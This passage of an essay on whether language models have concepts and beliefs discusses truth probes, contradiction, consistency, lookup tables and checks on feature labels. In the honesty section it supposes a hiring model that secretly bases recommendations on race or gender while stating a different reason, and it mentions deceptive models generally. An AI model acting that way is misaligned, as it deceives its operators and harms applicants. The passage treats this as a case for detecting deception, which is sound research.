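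Both conclusions depend on the probe, and Herrmann and Levinstein show that no single standard is enough to validate one. In earlier work, they tested probes that two other researchers had trained for accuracy. When they added sentences with "not" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is too weak a standard, because a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe could also be coherent. There is also some evidence against uniformity, since the direction in a model's hidden states that separates true statements from false ones can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

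Use is the hardest standard to test, because what a model writes depends on more than its beliefs. A model trying to deceive someone would benefit from true beliefs as much as an honest one, but it would write something different.

The standards apply to beliefs, and a false or incoherent belief about surgeons doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. A person has to be able to think about surgeons to believe something false about them.

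### What contradictions and consistency can prove

A contradiction doesn't prove a lack of understanding, as Hampton's students showed with car seats and furniture. Fodor gives another example, the rule that if P implies Q, and P is true, then Q is true. Someone may fail to recognize an argument of this form if P is half a million words long, but this doesn't mean they lack the concept of the rule.

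Taken strictly, the claim that contradictions prove a lack of understanding also undermines itself. The model's two answers contradict each other only if "surgeon" means the same in both. If the model has no concept of a surgeon, its two answers conflict for an English speaker, but the model has not contradicted itself about surgeons.

A failure can still be evidence that a model lacks a concept. Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that a model has the concept, and that models make this mistake 5% of the time if they have it and 50% of the time if they don't. One failure reduces the researcher's confidence to 47%, and a second, independent failure reduces it to 8%. A failure is much weaker evidence if models that have the concept often make the mistake. If they make it 20% of the time, roughly as often as Hampton's students did, one failure reduces the researcher's confidence only to 78%.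 A second failure on a slightly reworded question is also weaker evidence than a failure on a new task, because the two failures may have the same cause.

Consistency doesn't prove understanding either. A program could pass any fixed test by looking up stored answers. It would always answer that surgeons must be certified and that cardiac surgeons must be certified, without connecting the two answers. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence because of how they process information. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that his imagined machine lacks intelligence but holds that its use of language, not its inner workings, shows this.

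A language model may answer a short test on familiar categories much as a lookup table would, if it has memorized the answers from its training text. This is less likely when the test uses new combinations of facts. Suppose a prompt can include or omit each of 100 facts about invented jobs, and the right answers depend on which facts it includes. A lookup table would need answers for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) possible sets of facts. No model could store that many, so a model that answers consistently across a large random sample must be using a more general method.

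The model may still be using a shortcut, such as matching words in the question to words in the prompt. A further test is to change a fact stored inside the model. If the model uses the fact that cardiac surgeons are surgeons, changing the rule for surgeons should change its answers about both. In a lookup table, changing the answer about surgeons would not affect the answer about cardiac surgeons.

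### Honesty, harm and the labels on features

Herrmann and Levinstein connect these problems to honesty with the example of a company that uses a model to interview job applicants. The model might base a recommendation on an applicant's race or gender but give a different reason, and the company could not detect this from the explanation alone. A reliable way to read the model's beliefs would help expose this and other kinds of deception.

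But researchers have to develop such a method on settled questions, because they need to know the right answers. On those questions, a probe that tracks what scientists accept gives the same results as one that tracks what the model believes. The two probes could give different results on disputed questions, where people have the most reason to know what a model believes.

A model's own account of honesty or harm is also weak evidence of how it applies those concepts. In the "potemkin" tests, models could define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Someone who wants to know what a model counts as harm should also test how it classifies unfamiliar cases and whether its actions match those judgements.

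Labels on internal features need similar checks. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that the features researchers find in language models "fall far short of human concepts", because nothing in the models requires features to combine systematically or to stay the same across models. A feature labelled "honesty" might respond only to words about honesty, or miss some kinds of lie, much as absorption can leave an "animal" feature inactive on dogs. To check the label, researchers could test whether the feature responds to a lie in a story that never mentions lying or honesty. They could also strengthen the feature and see whether the model gives more truthful answers or only talks about honesty more often.
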